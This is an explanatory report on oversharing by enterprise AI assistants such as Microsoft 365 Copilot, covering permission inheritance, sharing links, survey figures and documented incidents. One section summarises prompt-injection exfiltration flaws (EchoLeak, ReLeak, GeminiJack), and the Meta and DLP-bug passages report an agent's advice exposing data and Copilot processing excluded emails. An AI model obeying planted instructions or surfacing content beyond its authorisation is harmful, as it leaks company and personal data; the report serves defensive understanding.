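# Permission-aware retrieval and oversharing in enterprise AI assistants

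## How does a workplace assistant find company documents, and what counts as oversharing?

A workplace AI assistant uses a language model to answer employees' questions from the company's own files, emails and chats. When an employee types a question, software searches for relevant material, and the model writes an answer from the results. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way. Permission-aware retrieval means limiting the search to material the employee has permission to open.

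Even with that limit in place, assistants often show employees information their employers never meant them to see, often because the permissions are too broad. The industry calls this oversharing, and Microsoft counts it among the most common risks organisations face when deploying Copilot. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, notes in *Top companies ground Microsoft Copilot over data governance concerns* that companies had similar concerns more than twenty years earlier about Google Search Appliance, a product for searching internal documents.

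### Three employees and six documents

Take an invented company. Ana works in HR, Ben works in sales and Chloe leads finance. Six documents matter to them:

| Document | Whom the company wants to read it | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| D1, employee handbook | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
| D2, sales forecast | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe |
| D3, salary table | Ana, Chloe | Ana, Chloe |
| D4, restructuring plan | Ana, Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe |
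| D5, customer contract | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe |
| D6, disciplinary file | Ana | Ana |

Only the restructuring plan has a mismatch, because someone saved it on an internal site that everyone in the company can open. Ben has never visited that site and does not know the plan exists. One morning he asks the assistant to help him plan next quarter.

### From question to answer

Before Ben types anything, software splits the company's documents into short passages, or chunks. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* (2025) compares three ways of splitting them: at a fixed size, at paragraph breaks (and then at sentence breaks if a piece is still too long), or where the meaning shifts between sentences. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a single spreadsheet row can be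 a passage. If the salary table is split this way, each passage contains one employee's pay.

An embedding model, a neural network that represents meaning as numbers, then turns each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search can match ideas as well as exact words. In Microsoft's example, someone looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". The passages and their vectors form the index, the searchable copy of the company's documents. Microsoft builds one index for the whole organisation from the text files on SharePoint, its system of internal sites for storing and sharing documents. The same index can therefore contain passages from both the handbook and the disciplinary file.

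When Ben asks his question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector p:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The cosine similarity between the question's vector and a passage's vector is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, which in practice means that the passage has little to do with the question. Developers can query Copilot's own index through Microsoft's Retrieval API, which, according to Microsoft, scores each extract by cosine similarity and returns at most 25 results. Many systems also run a keyword search alongside the vector search, because it does better on exact terms such as a contract number.

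The search is deliberately broad. Microsoft describes the Retrieval API as "optimized for context recall" and advises developers to pass every extract to the model. Recall is the share of relevant material that a search finds. Some newer systems run several searches for one request. Azure AI Search, for example, has a feature Microsoft calls agentic retrieval, which uses a language model to break a complex question into several narrower ones and runs them in parallel. Ben's request might become one search for revenue targets, another for contracts up for renewal and another for staffing changes in sales. He didn't ask about staffing, but it is relevant to planning a quarter, and the restructuring plan would match that search very well.

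In the last step, the software places the retrieved passages next to Ben's question and sends both to the language model, which writes the answer. Microsoft's term for tying an answer to retrieved material is "grounding". Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the broader name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages, fetched the closest few for each question and joined them to the question as the model's input.

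Lewis and colleagues had no reason to check who was searching, because anyone may read all of Wikipedia. A company does need to check, and cosine similarity can't distinguish between users. If Ben and Chloe type the same words, their questions have the same vector and the same nearest passages. The assistant therefore needs a separate way to determine which of those passages each of them may receive.

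### Who can open what

That decision depends on the access control list (ACL). *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines an ACL as a list attached to each document of the users and groups authorized to open it. Ben can open a document if its list includes him or a group he belongs to.

Groups save administrators from listing people one by one, but a single membership can give someone access to a lot of content. Microsoft's *Sharing and permissions in the SharePoint modern experience* explains that a person with permission to a site gets access to all of its content, and that a new member of a Microsoft 365 group gets access to the group's site, mailbox and calendar, so someone who joins for the calendar also gets the site's files.

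A document library inherits its permissions from the site that contains it, and a file inherits its permissions from the library, unless someone sets different ones. Ben could therefore gain access to the restructuring plan without anyone deciding that he should have it. When an employee creates a team site with the privacy setting "Public", Microsoft 365 automatically gives access to a group called "Everyone except external users", according to Microsoft's *Understanding permission levels*. This group includes essentially all staff, and its members can edit the site as well as read it. Microsoft reports that users do not always pay attention to the permissions of the place where they upload a file, so a manager might upload the plan to this site without noticing that doing so opens it to the whole company.

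A file stops inheriting permissions when someone shares it with a person who lacks access to it. SharePoint then copies the inherited permissions onto the file and adds the new person. Later changes to the library's permissions generally don't reach the file, although Microsoft notes that removing a user or group from the library also removes them from the files inside it. Over years of ordinary sharing, a site can collect many files whose permissions no longer match the site's.

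Sharing links add another route. SharePoint has three main types, and they differ in when a file comes within the assistant's reach:

- An "Anyone" link works for whoever holds it, inside or outside the company. Creating one does not make the file searchable. A person has to open the link first, and then the file becomes searchable for that person.
- A "People in your organization" link works for any member of staff who holds it. It too needs opening, but if the sender emails it or sends it in a Teams chat, the system activates it automatically for up to 100 individual recipients.
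- A "Specific people" link works only for those the sender names, and it puts the file within reach of their Copilot searches at once.

According to Microsoft, a company-wide link doesn't by itself make a file findable by every employee's assistant. If the restructuring plan had been on a private site with such a link, Ben's assistant could not have found it until he received or opened the link. On a site open to everyone, the assistant could find the plan without Ben doing either.

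The assistant inherits this arrangement because it searches on behalf of the signed-in user. Microsoft states that Copilot can access only the company data that user has permission to see. The index covers everyone's documents, and a permission check filters the results. When the check works, Ben gets nothing from the salary table or the disciplinary file, however well their passages match his question, but he does get passages from the restructuring plan because he has permission to open it.

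### Granted access and intended access

Granted access is what the permission system technically lets a person open. Intended access is what the organisation would let that person open if it decided deliberately. Write G for the set of documents a person can open and I for the set the organisation would choose. For Ben:

G = {D1, D2, D4, D5}

I = {D1, D2, D5}

Oversharing means the documents that are in G but not in I, and the exposure that results when an assistant uses them. For Ben, the only such document is D4. For Ana and Chloe, G and I are identical.

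The assistant might give Ben the revenue targets from the forecast and the renewal date from the customer contract. It might then advise him not to hire because, according to the restructuring plan, the company will merge his team with another in the second month of the quarter. That advice is probably the most useful part of the answer. Willison describes this sort of problem as one that AI systems cause by "working exactly as advertised", and quotes an executive at a data governance company on material that people "technically have access to but shouldn't have access to".

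Microsoft has used almost the same case to explain the problem to its customers. *From Oversharing to Optimization*, a post on its Copilot blog by alexpozin (2024), repeats an example from a company conference in which a question about the organisation's structure brings up confidential details of a coming reorganisation. The post lists several common causes, including site privacy settings that give the whole organisation access, which is what happened to D4.

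Software can look up who has been granted access to a document, but usually not who was meant to have it, because that usually isn't recorded. Microsoft's training material recommends a standard of "just enough access", under which each person can reach only the information their job requires. Its example of overexposure is an "HR Benefits" site that every employee can see, which Microsoft would restrict to the HR team. But many companies would want all their staff to read about their benefits, so the same setting would be correct for them, and inspecting the permissions can't show whether a company is one of them.

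Reading a document may not show who is allowed to see it either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes a test case in which HR has temporarily left a headcount planning file, with guidance on pay, in a general onboarding folder. The file has an innocuous name. A user tells an AI agent to share everything in the folder with a colleague, and the agent includes the planning file. The company meant that file only for HR and management, but the model did not have this information.

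Organisations commonly record some of their intentions as sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP) rules. A sensitivity label classifies a document, for example as "Confidential", and rules or encryption can act on that label. Administrators set DLP rules to block the processing or sending of content that carries a given label or matches a given pattern. Both help only where someone has applied them, and nobody had labelled the restructuring plan.

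### Three kinds of exposure

In Ben's case, overly broad permissions exposed the plan. To fix this, someone has to find the site and restrict access to Ana and Chloe. Replacing the assistant or adjusting the model would not change who can open the plan. Microsoft recommends that owners review who can reach their sites, tighten the permissions, and then run searches from accounts in different roles to see what still comes back. It also recommends asking staff whether they can still do their jobs, since a hasty clean-up can cut people off from documents they need.

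A control can also fail to apply. Suppose Ben asks what his colleagues earn. The ACL on the salary table excludes him, but the index holds an outdated copy of the ACL, so the assistant retrieves rows from the table anyway. Or suppose the company has a DLP rule to keep confidential contracts out of the assistant's answers, but a software fault stops the rule from running. In both cases the company made the right decision and chose the right settings, so a permissions review would find nothing to correct. Whoever runs the faulty component, often the vendor, has to repair it, and the company needs logs that show who received what before the repair.

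An answer can also reach someone without access to its sources, even when the asker's access was granted correctly and every check on the asker worked. Suppose Chloe asks the assistant to draft a reply to Ben about next year's budget. She is allowed to read the salary table, so the search uses it, and the draft mentions what two of Ben's colleagues earn. If she sends it without noticing, Ben will see the figures. A search that checks only the signed-in user's permissions will not catch this, because Chloe is the signed-in user. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking the permissions of all participants before any document reaches the model, and either leaving out material that some recipient is not allowed to read or asking the sender for explicit consent. The participants are everyone who asks for the answer, receives it or can later read it.

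Oversharing also happens outside email. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect people other than their user, describes shared accounts that expose one person's prompts and answers to another. It also reports that models leaked more in conversations with several people than in comparable one-to-one exchanges, where a leak reaches only one person.

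When confidential details appear in an answer, an investigator can first check whether every control worked as configured. If one did not, the case is a failed control. If they all did, the investigator can check whether the reader could have opened the source document directly. If the reader could have but should not have been able to, that points to an overly broad access grant. If the reader could not have opened it, the answer has reached someone the permission check did not cover.

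Some incidents involve more than one of these. If Ben copies the assistant's plan into an email to his customer, the customer learns about the merger from a document that Ben should not have seen. Closing the site would have prevented that, but it would not have protected the sales forecast in the same email, which Ben is allowed to read but the customer is not.

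## Which exposures have been documented, and what went wrong in each?

In November 2024 Business Insider reported that some companies had discovered after deploying Copilot that ordinary employees could use it to read an executive's inbox or sensitive HR documents. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) reproduces the central passages. IT departments at some companies had chosen loose settings, for example "allow all" for the HR software, instead of limiting access to the people who needed it. These settings caused little trouble until the average employee had a tool for finding the documents. A Microsoft employee familiar with customers' complaints told Business Insider that any "Joe Blow" could now log in, start Copilot and see the CEO's emails.

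According to this account, the employees had been granted access, so the fault lay in the permissions, as it did with Ben and the restructuring plan. The "allow all" setting explains the HR documents well enough, but the emails are harder to explain because employees don't normally have permission to open the chief executive's mailbox. One possibility is that the executive sent the emails to a Microsoft 365 group, whose mailbox every member can read.

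Microsoft responded with new tools and a guide to help customers with "oversharing and ongoing governance concerns", which attributed the problem to how customers managed their own data. Two weeks later, Computerworld's *Microsoft moves to stop M365 Copilot from ‘oversharing’ data* (Finnegan, 2024) reported that employees at some organisations had received payroll data, confidential legal files and strategy documents in Copilot's answers. Alex Pozin, a director of product marketing at Microsoft, told a conference session that such problems are typically "a by-product of collaboration". Pozin also said that cleaning up permissions is a big job because some companies' sites hold "millions" of files.

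Most of the new tools follow from that diagnosis. Some find sites with overly broad permissions, and others prompt the owners to review them. Restricted Content Discovery instead lets an administrator hide a site from Copilot without changing who can open it. That could limit the exposure while someone repairs the permissions, but Microsoft also recommends it for top-secret sites where a company wants to rule out accidental discovery. A company that uses it this way has decided that Copilot shouldn't search some material even for staff who are allowed to open it.

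The evidence for the 2024 cases gives few details. Neither Slashdot's post nor Finnegan's article names an affected customer, and the most striking claim comes from an anonymous employee. Marc Benioff, chief executive of Microsoft's competitor Salesforce, helped publicise the story. But Microsoft's own staff also described the problem in public. Pozin told the session that AI "can surface more information than you would have expected". So exposures of this kind almost certainly happened, but there is little basis for estimating how many companies had them.

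### The Australian government's trial

An official Australian evaluation provides firmer evidence. From January to June 2024, 60 government agencies tried Copilot with about 7,600 participants, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. The Digital Transformation Agency, which led the trial, reported in *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* that Copilot had let some participants open documents that they "should not have had permission to access".

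That wording suggests that the participants did have permission, and the rest of the evaluation supports this. Participants described sensitive data that colleagues had not classified or stored properly. The Digital Transformation Agency concluded that this was largely because their organisations had not checked the security of their stored information before adopting Copilot. One agency's representative said that poor management of SharePoint had led staff to information they shouldn't have had access to, and called this "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue".

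The evaluation also covers a possible failure of another control, document labelling, but describes no case in which it happened. Some agencies classified their documents with Janusseal, another company's labelling software, which did not work with Copilot. Interviewees warned that staff could therefore gain access to information they had no permission to see. Microsoft replied that this was a labelling issue, not a security issue, and that Copilot had a built-in fail-safe against it.

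This is the strongest public evidence of oversharing through a workplace assistant, because it comes from the organisation that ran the trial. However, the evaluation doesn't give the number of incidents, name the agencies or describe the documents. It also relies on what participants chose to mention in interviews, focus groups and surveys, so it can't show how often people found sensitive material and didn't mention it.

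### A fault in Copilot Chat

Some Microsoft customers had labelled emails "Confidential" and set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to keep them out of Copilot Chat. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was processing those emails anyway, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders don't appear to have been affected.

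In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, Underhill (2026) wrote on 20 February that Microsoft had begun rolling out a fix early that month and was still monitoring its deployment. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see".

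Suppose Chloe emails the company's lawyers about a restructuring and labels the email "Confidential". A copy stays in her Sent Items. On Friday she asks Copilot Chat to summarise her week, and the summary includes the email. The company had decided that Copilot should not process the email, but the software did not enforce that decision. This is not oversharing, because Chloe wrote the email and the company wants her to be able to read it.

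Microsoft's statement is therefore accurate about access, but the rule did not govern access. The company also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to reconcile with the fault. Office 365 IT Pros say the DLP policy failed to keep confidential material out of Copilot's responses. Both can be true only if "intact" means that customers' rules stayed in place but Copilot processed the emails anyway. Microsoft conceded that Copilot had not behaved as intended, because it is designed to exclude protected content.

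A company might want such a rule even for emails that the user wrote, because the user may pass on a summary without noticing what is in it, as Chloe might with her budget reply to Ben. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says the affected folders presumably contained whole threads, with other people's incoming messages as well as the user's replies. If a lawyer wrote to Chloe and she answered, Copilot could not have read the lawyer's message in her inbox, but it could have summarised the copy quoted under her reply.

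The NHS in England was apparently among the affected organisations. Microsoft's alert appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff, according to GMX. The NHS told BBC News that any emails Copilot processed would have stayed with the people who created them, and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

CW1226324 is the best-documented failure of a control in an assistant, because the vendor acknowledged it and issued a dated advisory. Its scale remains unknown. TechInformed noted that public copies of the incident feed omit when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. Kiteworks, which sells independent data controls and so has an interest in the argument, contends that some customers may have had to notify regulators, citing HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and Article 33 of the GDPR (the European data protection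 law). It argues that the legal question is whether the AI was authorised to process the content, so the user's right to read it would not settle the matter.

### The incident at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta exposed sensitive company and user data by following advice from an internal AI agent. The agent had answered a routine question with a series of steps, which made a large volume of data visible for about two hours to employees who would not normally have had access to it. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reported that Meta had confirmed the incident and that it triggered a "Sev-1" alert, Meta's label for a serious internal incident.

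The agent's advice led the engineer to make the data visible, which gave other employees unintended access for two hours. The agent did not retrieve restricted documents and put them in an answer, so limiting its search to what the engineer could open would not have helped. A second person checking the proposed steps might have caught the mistake.

Other accounts describe the incident differently, which affects which protection seems to have failed. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent that gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval". It omits the engineer who followed the advice, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent opened the data itself.

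Speak gives a different account in *Meta AI Agent Leaks Internal Data in Security Incident*, in which an engineer asked an agent to summarise extracts from a confidential design document and the agent added passages from unrelated internal wikis and employees' performance notes. That would be a serious retrieval leak, since the agent had broad access to internal systems and the engineer may not have had permission to read what came back. But this account conflicts with the one Meta confirmed, and Speak attributes it to unspecified "multiple reports" and people familiar with the matter, so it is not good evidence that such a leak took place.

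### Theft by outsiders

Outsiders can also try to steal a company's data through its assistant. In an attack called prompt injection, they plant instructions in something the assistant will later read, such as an email, and the language model may follow them as if they came from the user. Because the assistant is still searching on behalf of an employee, the permission check can approve every document it retrieves, even though the material then reaches someone with no access. The attack can work because the model does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text written by others.

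The first widely reported example was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at the startup Aim Security found it in January 2025 and published it that June. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim would not have had to click on anything. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and took about five months in all. The company said the flaw had not affected any customers.

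SearchLeak followed in June 2026. Underhill (2026) reported in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that it could have let attackers steal data from Copilot after a single click. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* that they could have reached company files, emails and login confirmation codes. Security researchers discovered the flaw, although Okemwa's headline suggests a real attack.

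The most recent example is ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Copilot that became public in December 2026. They begin with an email the target doesn't need to open. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers at Cato AI Labs who found them know of no case where they were used against real victims, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Some coverage was again more alarming than the facts, such as Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), whose headline refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims.

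In June 2025, researchers at Noma Security discovered a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of assistants for companies, and in a related search product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google patched the flaw and describes it as a weakness that "could lead to" leaks. The OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes the flaw as having "directly led to harm" but identifies no company that lost data.

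In a separate complaint about Google, a user named Bankston objected that Gemini had read files in his Google Drive without permission, according to Techzine's *Google Gemini reads Drive files without permission*. He could not say whether this happened to everyone, and suggested it might affect only people in a Google test programme. Google replied that users have to switch Gemini on themselves. There is no report that anyone else saw the files, so the dispute was over whether he had agreed to let Gemini read them.

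### The "Brenda" video

On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, co-founder of a technology advisory firm, posted a comedy sketch on TikTok about an employee called Brenda. When Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals, it finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", tells her that her job ends in February and suggests "transition-focused goals". *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in Fortune two days later, made clear that Brenda does not exist.

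The sketch is plausible and closely resembles the reorganisation example that Microsoft has used with its customers. John also quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, who says his firm has seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Bargury is in a position to know because Zenity monitors AI agents inside companies, but Zenity also sells protection against the problem and raised $125 million in August 2026 to do so. The article gives no names, dates or documents for any of these cases, so nobody outside Zenity can check them. It is also unclear from Bargury's wording whether the permissions were too broad or a permission check had failed.

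### How often did the reader lack permission?

| Case | Who could see what | Did that person have granted access? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot customers, 2024 | Staff: executives' emails, HR, payroll and legal files | Yes, according to the reports | Anonymous source; general acknowledgement by Microsoft |
| Australian trial, 2024 | Staff: sensitive government documents | Apparently yes | Official evaluation, without numbers |
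| CW1226324, 2026 | Users: summaries of their own labelled emails | Yes | Microsoft's advisory and statement |
| Meta, 2026 | Employees: company and user data | Only for about two hours, after an engineer followed the agent's advice | Confirmation by Meta |
| EchoLeak, GeminiJack, SearchLeak, ReLeak | Outsiders: company data within the assistant's reach | No | Findings by security researchers |
| Zenity's cases | Employees: "material information" | Unclear | A vendor's statement, without names |

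In none of the confirmed incidents did an assistant give an employee a document that the permission system would have stopped them from opening. The readers who clearly lacked access were the outsiders in the prompt injection cases, which were demonstrations by researchers. Speak's version of the Meta incident might be an exception if it were true.

One explanation is that permission checks usually work. Microsoft has built Copilot around the rule that users see only what they can already open, and a visible failure of that rule would seriously embarrass the company. But such failures are also hard to notice and confirm. If an outdated ACL let Ben's assistant retrieve rows from the salary table, Ben would have to realise that he shouldn't have them and report it. An investigator would then need to know what the index's copy of the ACL contained at the time, and that copy might have been corrected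 since. An overly broad permission is much easier to confirm, because it usually stays in place until someone changes it and anyone with an affected account can test it by opening the file.

The public cases therefore probably understate failed checks more than broad permissions. Broad permissions are still likely to be the more common cause, because Microsoft and the Australian agencies both describe them and an unreviewed setting is enough to create them, without any software fault.

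Most of these cases concern Copilot, but this does not show that other assistants are safer. Many companies use Microsoft 365, and journalists can obtain the service advisories Microsoft sends its customers. A company that builds its own assistant, or uses a less common one, can have the same problem without outsiders hearing of it.

### Why companies rarely publish these incidents

A company that publishes a case of oversharing usually has to admit its own mistake, because if its permissions were too broad, the vendor will reply that the assistant respected the settings it found. The company can blame the vendor if the cause was a software fault, as Microsoft's customers could in early 2026. Responsibility within the organisation can also be unclear. In the Australian trial, focus groups discussed who would be accountable if an employee unknowingly used sensitive data in a public document.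 It could be whoever stored the data, whoever wrote the document, whoever approved it, or all of them.

Publicity can also threaten the project. Microsoft (2025) warned its business partners that when users reach confidential data by accident, trust suffers and the IT department often has to slow or pause the deployment. Managers who have just bought thousands of licences have good reason to fix the permissions quietly and continue the deployment.

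The law does not always make these cases public. The GDPR covers personal data, so it does not apply to a leaked product strategy that contains none. Where Article 33 does apply, it requires the company to notify a data protection authority, but not to announce the breach publicly.

Some incidents never reach management. One commenter on Slashdot's post doubted that employees who had come across the chief executive's emails before Copilot arrived would have mentioned it. An employee who learns from an assistant what colleagues earn has the same reason to stay silent. The logs may not look suspicious either, since they would record an authorised user asking an ordinary question and receiving documents they had permission to open.

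Security researchers have an incentive to publish the flaws they find, because doing so brings them credit and often customers. The public record for EchoLeak and ReLeak includes dates and a history of fixes, although neither has a known victim. Cases in which employees came across salary files or restructuring plans are much harder to find in public sources. The Australian findings are available because a government agency evaluated its own trial and published the results, but the agencies where staff found the documents remain unnamed.

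## Why do correctly enforced permissions still expose so much?

The sales team at Ben's company can read the restructuring plan because someone saved it on a site open to all staff. Nobody decided that sales should have access, but the permission check has correctly enforced the site's setting ever since. Excess access usually builds up this way, through small choices that seemed harmless or convenient at the time.

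SharePoint's method of combining permissions makes access easier to add than to take away. A notice to administrators, Microsoft's *The Next Generation of File & Folder Sharing* (2026), explains that a person's effective access is the "most permissive combination" of direct, inherited, group and link permissions. Write G again for the documents Ben can open:

G = G(direct) ∪ G(inherited) ∪ G(group) ∪ G(link)

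Any one of these routes is enough to put a document in G, so an administrator has to close all of them to remove it. If someone had once shared the plan with Ben by name, removing his name would not end his access, because he could still open the plan through the company-wide group.

### How access accumulates

Sharing with the company-wide group "Everyone except external users" can expose more content than any other single setting. Dartmouth College warns its staff in *SharePoint and m365 Permission Update* that the group includes every faculty, staff and student account, which surprises most site owners. A department head who chooses it to share files with colleagues also gives every student access.

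Sharing links can stay active for years. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links* (2026), a post on a blog for administrators, explains that company-wide links never expire unless the person creating one sets a date or the organisation has an expiry policy. Microsoft began offering such a policy in March 2026, with limits of 7 to 730 days, but administrators can set it only from the command line, and it doesn't affect existing links. Old links are less dangerous than old group permissions because Copilot can use a company-wide link for someone only after that person has redeemed it, usually by opening it. This rule confuses some people. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) answers a reader who could not understand why Copilot could use a document "shared with everyone" for some colleagues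 but not others.

A folder with broken inheritance has its own permissions, which can be broader than those of the library containing it. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*, an article for IT staff, describes such folders inside restricted libraries. An administrator who checks only the library will see nothing wrong.

People also keep access from their previous jobs, which Petri lists among the usual causes of oversharing. Suppose Ben worked in finance before moving to sales. His old manager asks IT to leave his access in place for a while so that he can finish the accounts, and IT then forgets to remove it. Similarly, when the person who ran a site leaves, the files and permissions remain, but nobody is responsible for checking whether they still make sense.

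### When finding a file took effort

For years these permissions caused few visible problems because people rarely came across the files. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of a budgeting site at an invented company. Most employees don't know about the site, so its owner has never set proper permissions. Then Alex, a marketing specialist who shouldn't have access, asks Copilot about budgets and gets an answer from the site. The owner had relied, perhaps unknowingly, on the site's obscurity. Redmond (2026) writes in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that when Copilot was announced, security in organisations "happened through obscurity rather than well-planned protection".

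Ordinary search had already weakened this protection. Ben could have found the plan by typing "restructuring" into SharePoint's search box, but only if he suspected one existed. With the assistant, he only had to ask for help planning a quarter. Petri describes a finance analyst who has never looked for the payroll bonus spreadsheet but receives its contents after asking for a summary of compensation trends. Neither was looking for confidential files, so warning staff not to would not have helped.

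If 2,000 employees at a hypothetical company each ask the assistant five questions a day, it handles 10,000 questions daily. If one question in 20,000 happens to match the restructuring plan, the plan will turn up about once every two days.

Tools without language models can expose files in the same way. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) recalls that Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that suggested documents to users, caused the previous upheaval over SharePoint permissions by surfacing sensitive files. Copilot proved better at finding them. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* notes that an attacker who takes over one account can use the assistant to explore everything that account can reach.

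### How common is it?

Most available figures come from companies that sell tools to fix the problem. CoreView, which sells Microsoft 365 management software, surveyed 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, 86% of them in the United States. Its *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data.

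This figure measures concern rather than actual exposure, and it counts a company that waited two weeks to run a permissions report the same as one that abandoned Copilot altogether. Sources also disagree about what another of the survey's figures, 73%, measures. CoreView reports it as the share of respondents concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, while *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) describes it as the share of delaying or cancelling organisations that gave this kind of exposure as their reason. The more useful finding may be that 63% of organisations defer or limit access reviews because they take too much time.

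Syskit, another seller of governance software, commissioned the polling company Censuswide to survey 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees between May and July 2026. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing risk before deploying AI tools. The others had done a partial review or none. In the same survey, 47% named teams, groups and sites without owners as a key concern, and 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff. Companies may have opened those sites deliberately, so the 41% is not a rate of oversharing.

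In Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), 58% of respondents say that departments can open confidential content they should not see, yet 91% are confident that AI would show users only content they are authorised to see. Both answers can be true if those departments have permission to open the files, although Syskit presents them as a gap between confidence and reality.

Syskit also found that 90% of respondents had experienced or suspected a security incident in the past two years because of misconfiguration or excessive access. Only 39% had confirmed one, and the question covered Microsoft 365 in general, so the figure is weak evidence about assistants. A third vendor, ShareGate, asked about AI. Its press release, which the Manchester Times reprinted as *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, lists HR records among the exposed data in 30%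 of cases. This is closer to a rate of actual exposures, but it depends on respondents having noticed them and identified the cause correctly.

If the samples were random, the 66% and 43% figures would each have a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The larger uncertainty is who chose to answer and what they understood by "thorough" or "incident". Petri also cites a 2025 estimate by Concentric AI, a data security company, that 16% of business-critical data in the average Microsoft 365 organisation is open to too many people. That estimate is based on files instead of opinions, but it still depends on someone's judgment of how many people are too many.

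Independent sources give better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it occurs. In the analyst's report *Restricted SharePoint Search Limits Copilot Results*, Berry (2024) writes that "some organizations" had found Copilot returning sensitive information they had not properly restricted. The Australian government's evaluation found something similar but also gave no count. It is therefore reasonable to believe that excessive access is widespread in large organisations, but it is much less certain how often an assistant shows someone information as a result.

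### Who is responsible?

Microsoft says Copilot "does not elevate access" but makes existing access "far more visible and efficient". Many administrators agree. Petri calls the exposure of confidential data "a data management failure" and blames the whole profession, because IT departments knew about the mess and nobody scheduled time to clean it up. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros takes the same view of the earlier episode with Delve, saying that "Delve was never the problem".

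Critics reply that Microsoft created a new risk by making every forgotten file easy to find, and should have shipped protections with Copilot. Redmond, who also thinks customers' permissions were in a terrible state, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering". Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023, but Restricted SharePoint Search, its stopgap for hiding unreviewed sites, was not due to reach customers until April 2024, according to Berry, and was off by default.

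Microsoft is right that the permissions need fixing, because removing Copilot would leave the plan open to everyone. But the risk to the company depends on how likely someone is to find the plan as well as on who may open it, and by Microsoft's own account Copilot has made finding it more likely. The faulty permissions made the exposure possible, but they don't explain why it happened now.

The defence also overlooks Microsoft's part in shaping these permissions. Microsoft makes SharePoint as well as Copilot, and SharePoint gives all staff access to a new team site when the creator chooses "Public". Its company-wide links do not expire unless someone intervenes. A customer who accepted these settings years ago could not have known that a much better search tool would arrive.

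Safer defaults would also have made Copilot less useful. If Microsoft had kept it away from every site open to all staff until the owner confirmed the setting, Copilot would not have revealed the restructuring plan, but it also couldn't have used the employee handbook. Nobody could have confirmed the setting on sites without owners. Microsoft had no way of knowing which of these sites customers meant to be open, which is a reason not to expect it to repair old permissions by itself. That doesn't excuse launching Copilot a year before the tool for holding back unreviewed sites.

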